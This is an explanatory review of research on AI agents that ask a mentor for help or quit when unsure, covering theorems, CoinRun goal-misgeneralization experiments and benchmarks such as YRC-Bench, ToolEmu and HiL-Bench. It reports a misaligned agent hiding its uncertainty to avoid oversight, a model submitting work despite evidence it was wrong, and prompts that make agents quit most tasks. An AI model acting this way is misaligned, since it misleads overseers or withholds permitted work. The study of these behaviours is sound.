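The theorems assume a mentor who has one fixed policy and answers every query before the agent acts. A person who learns on the job, or hands over to a colleague with different habits, does not have a fixed policy. The workload is also heavy, since the agent in the two-policy example makes about 34,000 queries in a million steps. At one step per second, the mentor would have to answer a query about every 30 seconds, day and night, for more than eleven days. Over a hundred million steps, or about three years, the agent would still send a query about every 100 seconds.

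Plaut concedes that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents. He argues that in high-stakes areas people should not deploy agents they cannot at least partly supervise. Because people can be slow to answer, he also wants the agent to act cautiously while it waits, for example by doing nothing, though the theorems include no such waiting period.

The theorems hold even if the mentor is unsafe, but they are then much less useful. If the mentor has a 10% chance of ending up in Hell, the two-policy agent may have a chance of about 13%. The agent also can't do much better than its mentor, because it never uses rewards and so can't discover that another action gives more reward. The proof shows that the agent's chance of being in any set of states is within R of the mentor's, so the two-policy agent can get at most about 32,000 more reward than the mentor.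 Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor, as long as the advisor is "sane".

### Would the agent ask?

So far the agent has asked for help whenever the algorithm required it, but an agent with its own aims might avoid asking because a mentor could interfere with them. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its designers', would probably misreport its uncertainty and not ask for help. He intends the method for training, which may continue during deployment, rather than for catching such agents after deployment. The designers would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, which would give it a reason to ask, since it would learn more about that objective from the answers. He offers his theoretical work with mentors as a concrete example.

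The theorems support part of this reply by showing that an agent can ask less and less often and still earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. The mentor's answers are also the agent's only evidence of what it should do, so an agent that wanted to do well in this model would have a reason to ask.

However, the algorithm asks only because its designers gave it fixed rules for asking. It has no beliefs about its objective, and its queries don't reduce its reward. The theorems therefore don't show whether training can produce an agent that follows such rules, or whether an agent uncertain about its objective would choose to follow them if asking reduced its reward. An agent that had become confident in the wrong objective would have no reason to ask.

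### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) covers the case where there is no mentor to ask, and gives the agent a safe fallback action instead. At each step the agent sees an input and either commits to a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the reward for committing, with some noise, only when it commits.

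The origin represents a completely familiar input, where committing has a positive reward. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret compares the agent's reward with the reward of the better of the two actions at every step.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, an algorithm that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose T = 1,000, L = 1 and every input is 1,000 units from the origin. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time, and the agent can find out only by trying. A single attempt loses 999 in the bad case, but an agent that never tries misses out on a total of 1,000 in the good case.

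Their algorithm commits only within a distance of about ln T from the origin and abstains everywhere else. It divides the inner region into small cells and keeps committing in each cell until the average reward there is clearly negative, after which it abstains in that cell for good. For a million steps the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 the agent loses at most about 14 on any attempt. It thus learns from errors that are bad but not catastrophic. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues had suggested studying this kind of learning, giving the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning.

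The expected regret is at most of order

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · p

where v measures the variance of the noise and p is the probability that an input is at least ln T from the origin. For any fixed distribution of inputs, p goes to zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear. But the logarithms are expensive. With n = 1 and L + v = 1, and ignoring constants, the first term is larger than T until T reaches about 25 million, and an agent that always abstains never has a regret above T. The second term can be large as well. If p is 1/ln T, that term alone is about 72,000 for a million steps.

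This theorem doesn't require a mentor or a known policy class, but it makes stronger assumptions about the environment. The inputs must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, so neither an adversary nor the agent's own actions can influence them. The agent must observe rewards and know L and the noise level. It also needs a safe action in every situation, and a surgical robot halfway through an operation may not have one.

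Liaw and Plaut add that errors in their model are irreparable only for a given time horizon. A loss of one million is ruinous over a million steps but hardly matters over a trillion. A trap such as Hell, by contrast, lowers the agent's reward on every remaining step, however long the run. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying such traps in future work.

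## Experiments with game-playing and language-model agents

The Berkeley group and its collaborators have also tested the idea behind the theorems, that an agent should ask for help when it is unsure. Their experiments examine whether existing agents can tell when they need help. The results can't confirm or refute the regret bounds, because none of the experiments runs the algorithm from the proofs, the game-playing agents don't learn from the mentor's answers, and every attempt at a task starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one.

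### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character jumps over walls and gaps, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues used it to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, where an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end both fit everything the agent saw. The trained agent collects the coin about 95% of the time when it is in its usual place. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the right wall, still clearing every gap and enemy on the way.

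More varied training can fix this particular failure. Shah and colleagues replicated it in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), then trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. That agent went for the coin wherever it was. But this works only if the designers know beforehand which feature of the world will change, and Plaut argues that they can't cover every possible change.

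Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the agent ask for help instead. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever this agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step. A run earned 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The mentor had been trained on the kind of level used in the test, an advantage that a human supervisor in a new situation may not have.

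Five of the rules for asking used the probabilities that the agent gave to its actions. In the simplest, the agent asked for help when its most likely action had a probability below some threshold. With each of the five rules, the agent earned more than it did alone, even when it asked very rarely, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became unsure only when the level failed to end as usual.

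They next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and flags any input that lands far from it. One version used the screen image as input, and the other used the agent's internal features. Both did better than the five probability rules, though the image version only barely. Neither beat an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor sometimes takes over before the agent has gone wrong.

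The paper's abstract says that with every method based on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after a mistake. The detailed results support this for the probability rules. But with Deep SVDD on internal features, the agent asked throughout the level, and its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

To find out how much better an asking rule could be, the researchers trained two rules on the test levels, which a real designer could not do. Both far outperformed every other method and even the mentor playing alone. With the rule that used the screen as input, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. With the rule that used only the agent's internal features, the agent asked more often without the coin in view (13.4%) than with it (6.1%). This second rule had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where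 the coin often was.

This suggests that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin. A detector that relies on those features would then be unable to detect that the coin has moved.

### Handing over for good

Czempin and colleagues (2026) changed the rules in a follow-up, *Getting by goal misgeneralization with a little help from an expert*, which Plaut describes in his research agenda. Once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. They plotted each method's average return against how often the agent asked. Their baseline decides at random, at the start of each level, whether the mentor will play it.

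Two simple methods did best. With MaxProb, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action is too low. With Heuristic, it asks with a fixed probability q at every step, as in the random baseline of 2024. The established detection methods Deep SVDD and Ensemble did no better than random handovers. Plaut's explanation is that research on detectors usually deals with more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

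Heuristic works because a long run without finding the coin suggests that the agent is stuck. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked by step n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.01, this is about 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that finds the coin quickly will probably never ask, while one that is stuck at the wall almost certainly will. The new rule about control may also explain why MaxProb did well here after doing worse than random requests in 2024. An agent that asks at the wall and gets control back after one step will return to the wall, but a mentor who keeps control can go back for the coin.

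In both cases, asking late works only because reaching the wall does no harm. In Heaven or Hell, asking after opening the wrong door would be useless. Plaut proposes a version of CoinRun in which the wrong goal kills the character. He rates all the methods as only moderately successful even in the harmless version, where there was little to gain. The plotted returns lie roughly between 8 and 10, so even the agent that never asked usually got the coin, presumably because the coin was often in its path.

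### Preparing for an unknown expert

An agent needs a threshold for how unsure it must be before it asks for help, and the best threshold depends on a mentor and a situation it hasn't met yet. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark YRC-Bench, short for "learning to yield and request control", around this difficulty. At each step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent, called the novice, or an expert will act, and the policy can take control back from the expert. The designers must choose this policy using only the novice and its training tasks.

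The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid mazes from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen and five robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. The Procgen games include CoinRun, but with harder levels instead of a moved coin. The experts are agents trained on the test tasks, except in CLIPort, where they follow hand-written rules.

Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert typically earns 10 in 100 steps, then α = 0.5 deducts 0.05 for each of its steps. Leaving the whole task to the expert would then earn 5, or nothing at α = 1. The final score combines results for several values of α because users differ in how much they value an expert's time.

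To choose a threshold without the expert, the researchers simulate the test. They train a weakened novice on only a few tasks and have the fully trained novice act as the expert. The training tasks replace the test tasks, since the weakened novice does badly on them. The researchers then use the threshold that works best in this simulation for the actual test.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Methods that used the rehearsal performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, but no one method was best in more than three. Asking for help at random, with the probability chosen in rehearsal, was among the strongest methods. Rules based on the novice's action probabilities and similar scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

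The researchers then tested what limited the methods. Choosing thresholds with the real expert and the real test tasks helped little in most environments. Replacing the threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks helped substantially in 10 environments. These networks also did better in 15 environments when they received the raw observations and not just the novice's internal state, which is consistent with the CoinRun finding about the missing coin.

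The rehearsal is not fully independent of the test, because setting it up requires knowing how well the novice performs on the test tasks. An agent facing an unexpected situation would not have that information. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weakened novice.

### Quitting when unsure

Language models also assign probabilities to their possible answers. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They found that the models tuned for chat were badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match how often their answers were correct. However, correct answers still tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. A threshold can therefore help separate right answers from wrong ones even when a model is badly calibrated. For example, if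 a model gave 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly.

An agent that books flights or moves money takes many steps, and no single probability covers them all. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told such agents that they could quit. They used ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates the tools' responses. Its 144 scenarios involve 36 sets of tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each instruction is innocent but leaves out something important, and the simulator is designed to create conditions in which a careless agent will do damage.

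In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, and the note contains two addresses. An agent with the standard prompt assumes the first is right and sends the money. If the prompt includes detailed instructions on quitting, the agent stops and asks which address the user meant.

The researchers ran 12 models with three prompts: the standard one, one that mentioned the option to quit, and one that also listed when the agent must quit. For example, the agent had to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences for any available action. A colleague who didn't know about the test wrote the list. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The prompt with the list raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The prompt that only mentioned the option raised safety by 0.17.

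| Model | Safety, standard → detailed prompt | Helpfulness, standard → detailed prompt | Tasks quit with detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The averages combine two groups of models with very different results. The six proprietary models (three GPT models, two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro) gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models, from the Llama and Qwen families, gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. All of these models are now more than a year old.

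Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because its helpfulness score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Every scenario contained a trap, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harmless work the same prompt would interrupt. Bonagiri and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may matter less than the reminder to be careful.

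### Asking for missing details

Quitting ends the task, whereas the mentor in the theorems lets the agent carry on. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents ask for the information they need and then finish the job. Tu Trinh, who led the first CoinRun study, did this work at Scale AI. The benchmark has 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries. Human experts removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. One query is for the number of "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined.

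The agent can ask a simulated human questions. If a question targets one of the missing details, the agent receives the exact answer; otherwise it is told only that the question was irrelevant. Many of the missing details become apparent only as the agent works. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database request but not explore the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

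The benchmark scores questions by precision, the share that were relevant, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved. It combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

In April 2026, the four main models in the study solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the details from the start, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for missing details. On programming tasks, they solved 67–85% with all the details and 1–9% when they had to ask. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. The researchers examined 20 of its failures on database tasks in which it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it submitted its work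 despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong.

These results are out of date. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 77% on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Changes in the test may account for part of the rise, because some older models also score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% instead of 24%). But Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same leaderboard. The benchmark includes only tasks that its reference models almost never solved without asking, so the best agents probably now ask for most of the information they need.

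Training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning on 120 tasks of each kind, in separate runs. The model earned 0.3 for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one. On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, the trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

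Instructions matter here too, as they did for quitting. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents inside commercial coding tools, which provide their own prompts and ways of asking. Stronger instructions and a separate tool for questions raised the success rate from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Wording that worked well in one tool could make another perform worse.

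HiL-Bench measures whether agents notice missing facts, not whether they notice danger. A wrong guess fails the task but harms nobody. Every task has gaps, so an agent never has to recognise that it already knows enough. The simulated human is always truthful, whereas in practice attackers can exploit the answers to an agent's questions.

### What the detectors missed

The proofs assume that the agent can measure how far its situation is from those in which the mentor has already helped. Suppose the algorithm from the proofs measured this distance using the CoinRun agent's internal features. The mentor has shown the agent how to leap from a ledge towards a coin at the right wall. In a later level, the coin lies just below the same ledge, where the mentor would drop down. If the features leave out the coin, the distance between the two situations is zero, and the agent can leap again without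 asking for help. Local generalization fails for this distance, so the theorems' guarantees no longer apply. In the CoinRun experiments, none of the detectors reliably detected that the coin had moved.
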